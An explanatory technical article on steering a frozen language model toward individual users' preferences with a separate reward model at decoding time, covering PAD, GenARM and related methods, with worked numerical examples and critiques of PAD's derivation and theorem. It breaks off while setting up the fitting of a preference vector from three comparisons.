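# Steering a frozen language model toward one user's preferences with a separate reward model

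## What the method does and the ideas it builds on

Personalised alignment at decoding time makes a language model answer each user in the way that user prefers, without altering the model. A separately trained model scores the words that the language model might write next. These scores depend on the user and influence which words the language model chooses.

A building engineer and someone who has just bought a cabin might both ask, "What is needed for self-sufficient living spaces?" The engineer wants technical terms and specifications, while the cabin owner wants a few plain sentences. The same language model can serve both without any change to its weights, because a separate reward model raises the scores of words that lead towards the kind of answer each person wants.

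*PAD* (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is the best-known version of the method. Its training template uses that same question, under the instruction to be "expert and comprehensive". The paper also prints four versions of one internship offer letter. The expert version closely follows the conventions of such letters and includes a request for a signed confidentiality agreement, while the humorous one is signed "your new BFFs". The letters are a vivid demonstration but weak evidence, because the printed prompts also state each preference in words, so a reader can't tell how much of the change came from the second model rather than the prompt.

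### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, though English tokens are mostly whole words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far (the prompt plus whatever it has already written) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one.

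In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program either samples a token according to these probabilities or picks the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "all", the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77.

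Adding 1 to the logit of "the" in the first step multiplies that token's share by *e*, about 2.72, before the rescaling, because softmax exponentiates the logits. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.57 and that of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.28, so "the" becomes the most likely token without any change to the model.

A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. A frozen model computes the same logits from the same text for every user, and the method adapts to a particular user only by adjusting those logits afterwards.

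### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. Most of the field therefore works from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x* and two responses, one that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response *y* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), its reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring response 1 to response 2 is

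$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train a reward model, one adjusts its weights until the choices in the data become as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected). This is a pairwise loss: it falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

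An ordinary reward model fits one such score to everybody's choices. That score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists this compression among the weak points of preference data. In the example of the engineer and the cabin owner, if half the labellers are specialists who always pick the expert answer and half are beginners who always pick the plain one, the formula fits the pooled data best when both answers get the same reward, even though every labeller had a firm preference.

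The reward therefore has to depend on the user as well. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem using a reward that takes the prompt, the response and the user as inputs. PAD splits the reward into many features of the text and weights them by the preference vector *w*, a list of numbers that represents the user. If the user changes, or the same user's preferences change, only *w* changes.

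### The formula that makes steering possible

Given a reward, the obvious next step is to train the language model to get as much of it as possible. Done without restraint, this tends to fail. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it saw in training, and a language model that chases its score can wander off that territory or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

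$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the distribution over responses that the training optimizes, and π_ref is a fixed reference, which in RLHF is usually the same language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far π is from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

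This problem has an exact solution, known from earlier work, which Rafailov and colleagues make the starting point of their own method:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

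The new probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by *e* to the power of reward over β. Suppose the cabin question has only two possible answers, a plain one with probability 0.8 and an expert one with probability 0.2, and the engineer's reward is 2 for the expert answer and 0 for the plain one. With β = 1, the probability of the expert answer rises from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 93%, and with β = 4 to only 29%.

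Nothing in this formula says that the new distribution has to sit in the weights of a retrained model. The right-hand side asks for two things, the probabilities of the existing model and a reward. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, take it at its word. They put the frozen language model, the base model, in the place of the reference and let a reward model adjust its output during writing. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

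$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{decode}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

For a second user, swap in a second reward. RLHF would need another training run.

There is a catch, and it's a big one. Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different responses of just ten tokens, so nobody can compute the sum directly. The way round is to work token by token. The base model's log-probability for a response is already a sum over its tokens. If the reward is such a sum too, one can score each candidate for the next token *v* as

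$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid \text{text so far}) + \lambda \times \text{token reward}(v)$$

where λ, the guidance weight, does the job of 1/β. Any rescaling now runs over one vocabulary at a time. This step-by-step version matches the formula for whole responses only if each token's score already reflects how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, and PAD's derivation sets out to supply such a score.

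Because of this multiplication, the method cannot produce an answer that the base model would never write, and a very unlikely answer needs an enormous reward. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue that a frozen model can already produce the personal answer. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write many candidate answers to each prompt, then picked the one that shared the most wording with what the user had actually written. The match kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but general-purpose reward models choosing from the same candidates captured only a small part of the gain.

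Some of that improvement is guaranteed, since the best of a hundred draws can't be worse than the best of ten. The wide gap between the ideal choice and the reward models' choice is better evidence for the paper's interpretation that selection is the bottleneck. But shared wording is a narrow measure of what a person likes. Also, when Ma and colleagues used their own scoring model to steer the writing directly, they got only part of the improvement they had gotten by choosing among finished answers.

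### Other ways to fit a model to a user

Steering is an alternative to three older approaches. They differ mostly in what needs training and what the system must store for each user. In the table, *k* is the number of preference dimensions, such as "helpful" or "humorous".

| Approach | What somebody must train | What the system keeps per user | What runs for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning per user | The model, or an add-on to it, once for each user | A set of weights | The model with that user's weights |
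| Merging fine-tuned models | *k* language models, one per dimension | *k* mixing proportions | One merged model, or all *k* if the system mixes their outputs |
| Prompting | Nothing | Text: stated preferences or past examples | The model, with a longer prompt |
| Steering at decoding | One reward model for everybody (*k* of them in GenARM) | A preference vector, or the text that yields it | The base model and the reward model, at every token |

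The most direct way to personalize a language model is to fine-tune it for each user. Few people would retrain the whole model each time, so the common shortcut is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. Storing an adapter for every user still takes considerable space. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) counted 4.19 million parameters per user for one such method on a 7-billion-parameter model, which they project to 8.60 gigabytes for 1,024 users.

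The LINEUP paper also finds that less of an adapter seems to be personal than one might think. Using 32 directions learned from other people's adapters, it accounts for 54% to 68% of the change that a new user's adapter makes to the model (measured as a sum of squares), while 32 random directions account for under 1%. LINEUP itself shares nearly everything across users and fits just eight numbers for each one. It beat the per-user adapters on all six tasks of a standard benchmark. LINEUP isn't a steering method, since it alters the model's internal computation, and its eight numbers work only on top of a large shared bank of adjustments. Still, the result is encouraging for attempts to describe a user with a short vector.

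Merging avoids training a model for each user. Developers train one model to be helpful, another to be harmless and a third to be funny, then average their weights in whatever proportions a user wants. However, each new dimension requires fine-tuning another full-sized language model. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists how many models several methods need to train. GenARM also trains one model per dimension, but these are reward models and can be much smaller than the model they steer. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model.

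Prompting needs no training. The prompt either states the user's preferences or includes relevant examples that a program retrieves from the user's past. With retrieved examples, the result depends on how good the retrieval is, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The added text takes up room in the prompt and adds computation to every request. Prompting is so easy to set up that any steering method has to outperform it to be worth the effort.

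Steering keeps the per-user part small without fine-tuning the base model. Chen and colleagues describe PAD as needing no additional training. This is true of the base model and of each new user, but someone still has to train the reward model once. They used the same reward model, without retraining, to steer base models from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The reward model has to run alongside the base model for every token. Xie, Wu and colleagues add that reward models are hard to inspect and sensitive to adversarial input, so a system that steers with one has these weaknesses too.

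Chen and colleagues released PAD in October 2024, the same month GenARM appeared, and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Controlled Decoding (2023) and ARGS (early 2024) had already steered frozen models with a reward, but both used a single reward for all users. PAD made the token-level score depend on the person. PARM (2025) replaced GenARM's several reward models with one that takes the user's mix of preferences as an input, and CARD (2026) combined reward-guided decoding with adaptation for clusters of similar users. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues replaced the billion-parameter reward model with a network of 1 to 30 million parameters that takes the base model's internal states as input.

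A system of the PAD type has four parts to build:

1. A token reward, which scores each candidate for the next token given the text so far.
2. A preference vector *w*, which stands for one user and weights the features that go into that score.
3. A personalised reward model, trained on preference pairs, which computes the token reward for any *w*.
4. A decoding rule, which adds the token reward, times λ, to the base model's log-probability and picks a token.

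## Choosing a reward that can score one token at a time

A labeller who compares two replies to the cabin question marks which reply is better overall, without rating individual words. During decoding, however, the program has to choose between "solar" and "the" when the answer is only half a sentence long, so it needs a reward for each candidate token. Researchers have tried four main ways of getting token rewards from labels that cover only whole answers.

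### What a token's score should be

There is an exact answer, although nobody can compute it for real text. The steering formula makes the probability of a whole response proportional to its base-model probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. To find the probability of a next token *v*, add up that product over every response that starts with the text so far, *s* (which includes the prompt), followed by *v*. This gives

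$$\pi^{*}(v\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s,v)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish the response. With λ = 1/β, the exact token reward is

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s,v)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

A token gets a high score if the base model's completions from that point tend to earn a high reward. The score gives the best completions more weight than a plain average would, because steering can still favour them when choosing later tokens.

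Suppose the base model opens its answer to the cabin question with "Install" or "You" with equal probability. After "You", it always writes a decent answer with reward 1. After "Install", it writes a muddled list with reward 0 99% of the time and an excellent specification with reward 2 the other 1%. With β = 1, the exact score is log(0.99 + 0.01 × *e*²) = 0.06 for "Install" and 1 for "You". Steering with these scores raises the chance of opening with "You" from 50% to 72%.

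Every practical method approximates the exact score.

### Using a reward model built for whole responses

The cheapest approximation is to take an ordinary reward model and show it the unfinished text. ARGS does this. Its token reward for *v* is simply

$$r(x,\ \text{response so far} + v)$$

The reward model was trained only on complete responses, so its score for a fragment may mean very little. "You should ignore" looks like bad advice, but the sentence might continue "anyone who asks for your password". Xu and colleagues encountered an obvious form of this problem when they tested ARGS. At its default weight of 1.5, ARGS produced gibberish on a set of prompts that call for longer answers, and they had to lower the weight to 0.4 to stop it. On 300 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred ARGS to a conventionally fine-tuned model in 24% of comparisons and preferred the fine-tuned model in 71%. Xu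 and colleagues developed a rival method, so their tests may not be impartial, though GPT-4's judging is unlikely to explain the gibberish.

DeAL and Transfer Q* let the reward model see finished text. For each candidate token, the program has a language model write out the rest of the answer, and then scores the result:

$$r(x,\ \text{response so far} + v + \text{completion})$$

Scoring full completions suits the reward model but takes an enormous amount of computation. With ten candidates per step, a 128-token answer needs 1,280 completions. Xu and colleagues measured 131 seconds for one such answer with Transfer Q*, against 7.3 seconds for their own method. Transfer Q* took that long even though the implementation stops each completion after 20 tokens, which means the reward model still scores a fragment. One completion also gives only a noisy estimate of a token's value. In the example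 above, a single completion after "Install" misses the excellent specification 99 times in 100.

The third approach is to train another network to predict, from a fragment, how the finished response will turn out. FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein published in 2021, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the finished text will have some attribute *a*, such as formality. Bayes' rule then gives

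$$P(v\mid s,a)\ \propto\ P(v\mid s)\,P(a\mid s,v)$$

The token reward is the logarithm of the last factor, and the rule is exact if the classifier is right. Controlled Decoding replaces the yes-or-no attribute with a reward. Its prefix scorer learns the value of a fragment, which is the average reward of the responses that the base model would go on to write:

$$V(s,v)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s,v)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

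Controlled Decoding scores a token by the plain average of the rewards it could lead to, whereas the exact score is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance and another always leads to a reward of 2. Controlled Decoding scores both at 2. With β = 1, the exact score is 3.3 for the first and 2 for the second. The plain average would be correct if the base model generated the rest of the answer without steering, but steering continues at the next token.

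A value function's more awkward limitation for personalisation is that it predicts one reward under one base model. A new user with a new reward therefore needs a new prediction, unless the user's preferences can be separated from the text. PAD's derivation is an attempt to separate them.

### Writing the reward as a sum of log-probabilities

GenARM avoids the problem of fragments by changing the form of the reward model itself. It is a language model with its own next-token distribution, π_r, and the reward of a response is the sum

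$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Training applies the usual pairwise loss to this sum, so the labels still concern whole responses, but each term is a ready-made token reward. The decoding rule multiplies two distributions:

$$\pi(v\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid s)\,\pi_r(v\mid s)^{\lambda}$$

For several preferences at once, GenARM adds up the scores of several such models, each multiplied by a coefficient that the user sets.

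Forcing a reward to be a log-probability looks like a serious restriction. A log-probability is never above zero, for example, and a reward can be any number. Xu and colleagues prove that nothing is lost. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since such an amount cancels out. The theorem is that every reward has an equivalent of the form log π_r(*y*|*x*), and the proof takes two lines:

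1. Given any reward *r*, set $\pi_r(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)}/\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, which is a probability distribution over responses.
2. Then $r(x,y)-\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, which does not depend on *y*.

Any distribution over responses factors into next-token probabilities, so the sum over tokens comes for free.

The theorem covers whole responses, however, and decoding goes token by token. Xu and colleagues cross from one to the other by analogy with earlier methods for combining language models. The "Install" example shows how far apart the two can be. Using the rewards 2, 0 and 1, the distribution in step 1 gives 76% of its probability to the two answers that start with "Install". Here are the resulting scores at the first token, next to those of the other approaches:

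| Token reward | "Install" | "You" | Chance of opening with "You" at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.06 | 1.00 | 72% |
| One completion, in 99 cases out of 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Average reward (Controlled Decoding) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Log-probability (GenARM) | −0.28 | −1.41 | 24% |

GenARM's score favours "Install" because an excellent answer starts that way, even though this base model almost never writes that answer. After choosing "Install", the program produces the muddled list 93% of the time. Overall, it gives the muddled list 70% of the time, compared with 26% under the exact formula.

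A different π_r would give the right result under the token-by-token rule, but it would have to depend on the base model. Nothing in training favors it, because each class of equivalent rewards contains only one reward that is a log-probability, as Xu and colleagues also prove. They see training without a base model as an advantage, since one reward model can then steer many base models. But it also means the reward model has no information about which endings a given base model is likely to write. The example is extreme, since real training pairs seldom contain text that the base model would hardly ever write.

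A milder side effect can occur when GenARM's reward model starts as a copy of the base model, as it did in one experiment. Before any training, the rule with λ = 1 squares the base model's probabilities and rescales them. In the earlier illustration, this would raise "all" from 44% to 58% without any preference data.

The theorem also leaves open whether a network can find the right π_r from a limited number of pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) works out how a training step on one response changes the log-probability of another. Each pair of tokens, one from each response, contributes a coefficient between −2 and 2. This coefficient is the inner product of two lists, one for each token. Each list has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities.

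Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of one half each in two similar contexts. The coefficient is +0.5 for "big" with "big" and −0.5 for "big" with "large". A training step that rewards "big" in a chosen answer therefore lowers the probability of "large" in the similar context, though the labeller probably didn't object to "large". A reward model that outputs a single number doesn't have this built-in competition between words, because its scores don't have to add up to one. The competition may partly explain why GenARM did poorly in some later tests.

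### PAD's route from features to a log-ratio

PAD also gets its token reward from a language model's probabilities, but it divides them by those of an untrained copy and brings in the user through a vector. Chen and colleagues start by writing the reward for adding token *a* to the text *s* as

$$R(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

Here φ(*s*, *a*) is the list of features, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If "kilowatt-hours" scores 0.8 for technical detail and −0.2 for plainness, an engineer with *w* = (1, 0) gives it a reward of 0.8, and a cabin owner with *w* = (−0.5, 1) gives it −0.6.

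PAD's look-ahead uses an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) considers tasks that share the same environment and differ only in what earns a reward. One of its examples is a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary. If the producer can forecast how much of each good a plan will yield, it can value the plan at any prices by multiplying those amounts by the prices and adding up the results.

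The forecast quantities are the successor features, ψ. For text, ψ(*s*, *a*) is the expected sum of φ over token *a* and all the tokens after it, and the expected total reward is

$$Q(s,a)=w\cdot\psi(s,a)$$

Only *w* depends on the user. In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others it had never practised on.

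PAD doesn't learn ψ directly. It gets the look-ahead from a result in a follow-up to direct preference optimization by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. Let V*(*s*) be the value of the text so far when the best policy π* writes the rest, after deducting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. (A policy is a rule for choosing the next token.) Let Q*(*s*, *a*) be the corresponding value of choosing *a* next, and *s′* the text with *a* added. Two standard relations hold for the best policy:

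$$\beta\log\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=Q^{*}(s,a)-V^{*}(s)$$

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^{*}(s')$$

Substituting the second line into the first and moving the reference term across gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^{*}(s')-V^{*}(s)$$

When the reward arrives only at the end of the response, *r*(*s*, *a*) is zero for every earlier token, so the log-ratio on the left is the change in value that the token causes. In the running example, with the base model as the reference, the prompt has a value of 0.64. "Install" lowers it to 0.06 and "You" raises it to 1, so the log-ratios are −0.58 and +0.36. Adding these to the base model's log-probabilities gives "You" a 72% chance, which is exactly right.

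When the token rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the pairwise loss. A language model trained on whole-response comparisons can therefore supply look-ahead token rewards without a separate value network. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed β, a log-ratio of this kind can represent every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for GenARM's form.

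There is some evidence that the token scores assign credit to the right words. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores singled out the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. But this is one example, and the same paper shows that the scores can mislead a wide search. Using them to search with five candidate texts at a time instead of one improved the summaries' win rate by 10 to 15%, but with more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

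Chen and colleagues' final step is to bring the user back in. They define log π̂(*a*|*s*) as the features of a token and require that

$$\log\pi(a\mid s,\text{user})=w\cdot\log\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)$$

The token reward becomes *w* times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability, and the program picks the token that maximizes

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a\mid s)+\lambda\,w\cdot\log\frac{\hat{\pi}_{\theta}(a\mid s)}{\hat{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

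where θ marks the trained model. Without *w*, this is an existing method known as proxy tuning or emulated fine-tuning, which Rafailov and colleagues had already connected to the same theory. The new part is the vector.

### Where the derivation is loose

The PAD paper uses β in two ways. Up to the training loss, β is the strength of the penalty on drift, so a larger β keeps the text closer to the reference model. In the decoding rule, β multiplies the token reward, so a larger β moves the text further from the reference model. Chen and colleagues note that the meaning "slightly differs", but it has nearly reversed. Their definition of the best policy also works out to a factor of β² on the log-ratio, while the rule they call equivalent has a factor of β. The two agree at β = 1, the value in their experiments.

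According to the underlying theory, β should cancel, because the exponent is (Q* − V*)/β and Q* − V* equals β times a log-ratio. This leaves the log-ratio with a weight of exactly 1. Any other guidance weight is a tuning choice that the derivation does not justify.

A related error is that the appendix sets Q* − V* equal to β log π*, while the main text sets it equal to β times *w* times the log-ratio. The two differ by the reference model's log-probability. Decoding needs the log-ratio because the base model already contributes its own word probabilities, and adding the reference model's would count ordinary fluency twice.

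The vector itself is a bigger puzzle. A dot product with *w* needs a list of features, yet the log-probability of a token is one number. Chen and colleagues report that they attached a layer with 4,096 outputs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but they don't explain how these outputs become the score of a token. At least three readings fit the description:

- The 4,096 outputs are *w*, and each entry multiplies the same log-ratio. Then only the sum of the entries matters. Two users could differ in how hard the reward model pushes, or even in the direction, but not in which words it favours. Any finer personalisation would have to come from the stated preference, which the reward model also reads in its prompt.
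- The vector *w* rescales the model's internal state, which has 4,096 numbers, before the model turns that state into token probabilities. Different users could then favour different words.
- The model produces 4,096 separate distributions over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That is some 525 million numbers at every step, which makes this reading hard to believe.

The paper links to released code, but its equations and pseudocode don't settle which reading is correct. This matters a good deal because, under the first reading, the preference vector would have almost none of the effect it has in the theory.

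Even with a proper vector, the equation that ties *w* to the log-probabilities can't hold for every user. Doubling *w* squares every probability, so two tokens at 0.5 each become 0.25 each and no longer add up to one. The best policy isn't linear in *w* either, since V involves logarithms of sums of exponentials. If all the rewards in the "Install" example double, the exact chance of opening with "You" becomes 83%, while doubling the old log-ratios and rescaling gives 87%. PAD's linear form doesn't follow from the theory, but the error is small here, and the form may be a serviceable approximation.

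A further assumption is that the base model and the reference model are the same. V* depends on how the text is likely to continue, which in turn depends on the reference model's probabilities. But Chen and colleagues use a Llama 3 model as the reference, while some of their base models come from other families, which also split text into different tokens. Suppose a stronger base model follows "Install" with the excellent specification nine times out of ten. The exact formula now gives "Install" a 71% chance, but the log-ratios from the old reference still give it 28%, which steers the stronger model away from its best answer. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether PAD helps a given base model.

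Log-ratios are also least reliable for rare words. If training raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its log-ratio is 2.3, while a sensible token that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 gets only 0.7. A word that grammar requires may be almost certain under both models, so its log-ratio is near zero. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, choose tokens by the log-ratio alone. They find that this typically produces degenerate text without a safeguard, so they consider only tokens whose probability under the trained model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. PAD is partly protected because it adds the base model's log-probability to its score and chooses only from that model's most likely tokens.

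### The guarantee for a new user

One reason for separating *w* from the text is to serve users whose preferences did not appear in training. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem about this. Suppose a system has found the best policies for users with vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and a new user arrives with $w_{n+1}$. The theorem limits how much reward the new user loses when the system reuses what it has learned, compared with a policy made for that user:

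$$\text{loss}\ \le\ H\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w_{n+1}-w_j\rVert$$

Here φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have, and the last factor is the distance from the new user to the nearest known user. The paper never defines *H*, but the proof uses *T*, the maximum number of tokens in a response, in its place. The closer the new user is to a known user, the smaller the possible loss.

The theorem adapts one by Barreto and colleagues, who have

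$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_{n+1}-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values of the old policies. Text generation normally has no discount, so replacing 1/(1 − γ) with the number of tokens is reasonable. PAD's version also drops the factor of 2 and drops ε, which means assuming the estimates are perfect.

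That factor comes from the two steps Barreto and colleagues use to compare the new task's best policy with an old policy. They first bound the difference between what each task's best policy earns on its own task, and then the difference between what the old policy earns on the old task and on the new one. Each difference can be as large as the full distance. Chen and colleagues' proof has only one such step, and it treats the rewards of two different policies as if they came from the same text.

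PAD's theorem also changes how the system picks an action. In Barreto and colleagues' theorem, the system works out what each old policy would earn under the *new* preferences, then picks the most promising action. In PAD's theorem, the system picks the action using the old users' own values.

A small example shows that PAD's bound is false as printed. Suppose the only feature is +1 for an ornate word and −1 for a plain one, and the response has three words. The old user likes ornate words very slightly (*w* = 0.01), and the new user dislikes them (*w* = −1). The first word is already set, and it is ornate. The best continuation for the new user is two plain words, for a total reward of −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Following the old user's values gives two more ornate words and a total of −3, a loss of 4. But the bound allows a loss of at most 3 × 1 × 1.01 = 3.03. Restoring the factor of 2 raises the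 limit to 6.06, which is enough to cover the loss. If the system instead revalues the old policy under the new preferences, as Barreto and colleagues require, it picks the two plain words and the loss is zero.

Even a corrected bound would guarantee little for long text, because it grows with every token. If φ_max = 1 and a new user is at a distance of only 0.1 from a known one, the printed bound is 12.8 and the corrected one 25.6 for 128 tokens, the length of the longest responses in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The printed bound therefore allows a gap at which, under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would choose the ideal answer over the actual one more than 99.999% of the time. For 1,000 tokens, the printed bound rises to 100.

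The theorem also describes a different policy from the one PAD runs. The theorem's policy compares the values of several stored policies at each token, while PAD puts the new *w* into a single trained model and adds the result to the base model's log-probabilities. And φ_max could be almost any size, because PAD's features are log-ratios, which have no upper limit when the reference probability is close to zero.

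## Turning a user's preferences into a vector

PAD's formulas take the preference vector *w* as given, so a system has to obtain it separately. Some users will describe what they like in a sentence, others will only ever pick one answer over another, and new users will have done neither.

### Asking the user directly

In PAD, the user states a preference in words, and an extra output layer, called a head, is trained to turn the sentence into *w*. This suits a new user who knows what they want. Chen and colleagues tested it on three dimensions they describe as unseen in training (expert, informative and creative). They combined these with their opposites to make eight preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, PAD improved on the base model for all eight, and by more than putting the preference in the prompt did. However, "expert" may not have been entirely new, since PAD's training template already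 includes a request for it.

The weakness is that nothing corrects the vector when a user's sentence describes their preferences wrongly. For example, a user who asks for expert answers but then always prefers the plain ones keeps the expert vector.

Instead of describing their preferences in a sentence, users can set explicit weights on named dimensions. For example, a user might set 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for humour, with the weights summing to one. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for humour then gets a total of 0.66, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.62. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 0.58 and 0.66, so the funnier answer ranks first. Few people know their own preferences precisely enough to choose between these two sets of weights.

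The scales of the rewards matter as much as the weights. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the methods' average humour scores ranged from −1.39 to 1.50, while one of the helpfulness scores ranged only from 0.31 to 0.67. With equal weights, humour would count about eight times as much as that helpfulness score in choosing between the methods. And if weights can't be negative, a user who hates jokes can only set the humour weight to zero, which doesn't reduce the jokes the base model already makes. Explicit weights work best when there are only a few dimensions, their scales are comparable, and users can see what each weight does.

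### Inferring the vector from choices

The alternative is to show the user pairs of answers and work backwards from the choices. Four methods do this with different forms of reward:

| Method | Reward of response *y* for user *u* | Shared by all users | Specific to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*ᵤ), computed by a neural network | The network, and an encoder that reads comparisons | *z*ᵤ, which the encoder computes without further training |
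| PReF and LoRe | *w*ᵤ · φ(*x*, *y*) | The base rewards φ | *w*ᵤ, fitted to the user's comparisons |
| PAL | Higher the closer *y* lies to the point *z*ᵤ | The space of responses and a set of prototype points | *z*ᵤ, fitted to the user's comparisons |

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which trains the base rewards on pairs labelled with the choice and who made it. Learning φ and all the users' vectors together is unstable, because the two are multiplied together and training can settle on uninformative vectors. PReF therefore starts with a standard matrix factorisation of the table of users and choices, then refines the result with the pairwise loss.

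The individual entries of the resulting vectors need not have any meaning. Multiplying *w* by any invertible matrix leaves every reward unchanged if φ is transformed to compensate. No single entry has to represent a trait such as humour, so the entries can't simply be given to the user as sliders for such traits.

*LoRe* (2025) uses the same weighted sum, and in its evaluation it made better predictions for unseen users than the methods it was compared with. PAL replaces the sum with a distance. In its simplest form the reward is −‖*f*(*x*, *y*) − *z*ᵤ‖², where *f* places each response in the shared space and *z*ᵤ is the user's ideal point. This reward can favor a medium amount of a feature, such as an answer of about 200 words, whereas a weighted sum can only favor more or less of it.

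These rewards all score complete responses, so steering with them still requires a way to score single tokens. If PAD's token features are a list, their sum over a response can serve as φ(*x*, *y*), and *w* can be fitted to a user's choices in the same way.

### A vector from three comparisons

Suppose the features are technical detail and humour, and an engineer has made three choices. For each one, let *d* be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer. With φ fixed, PReF's fitting step is an ordinary logistic regression, which finds the *w* that maximizes

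$$\sum_i \log\sigma(w\cdot d_i)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

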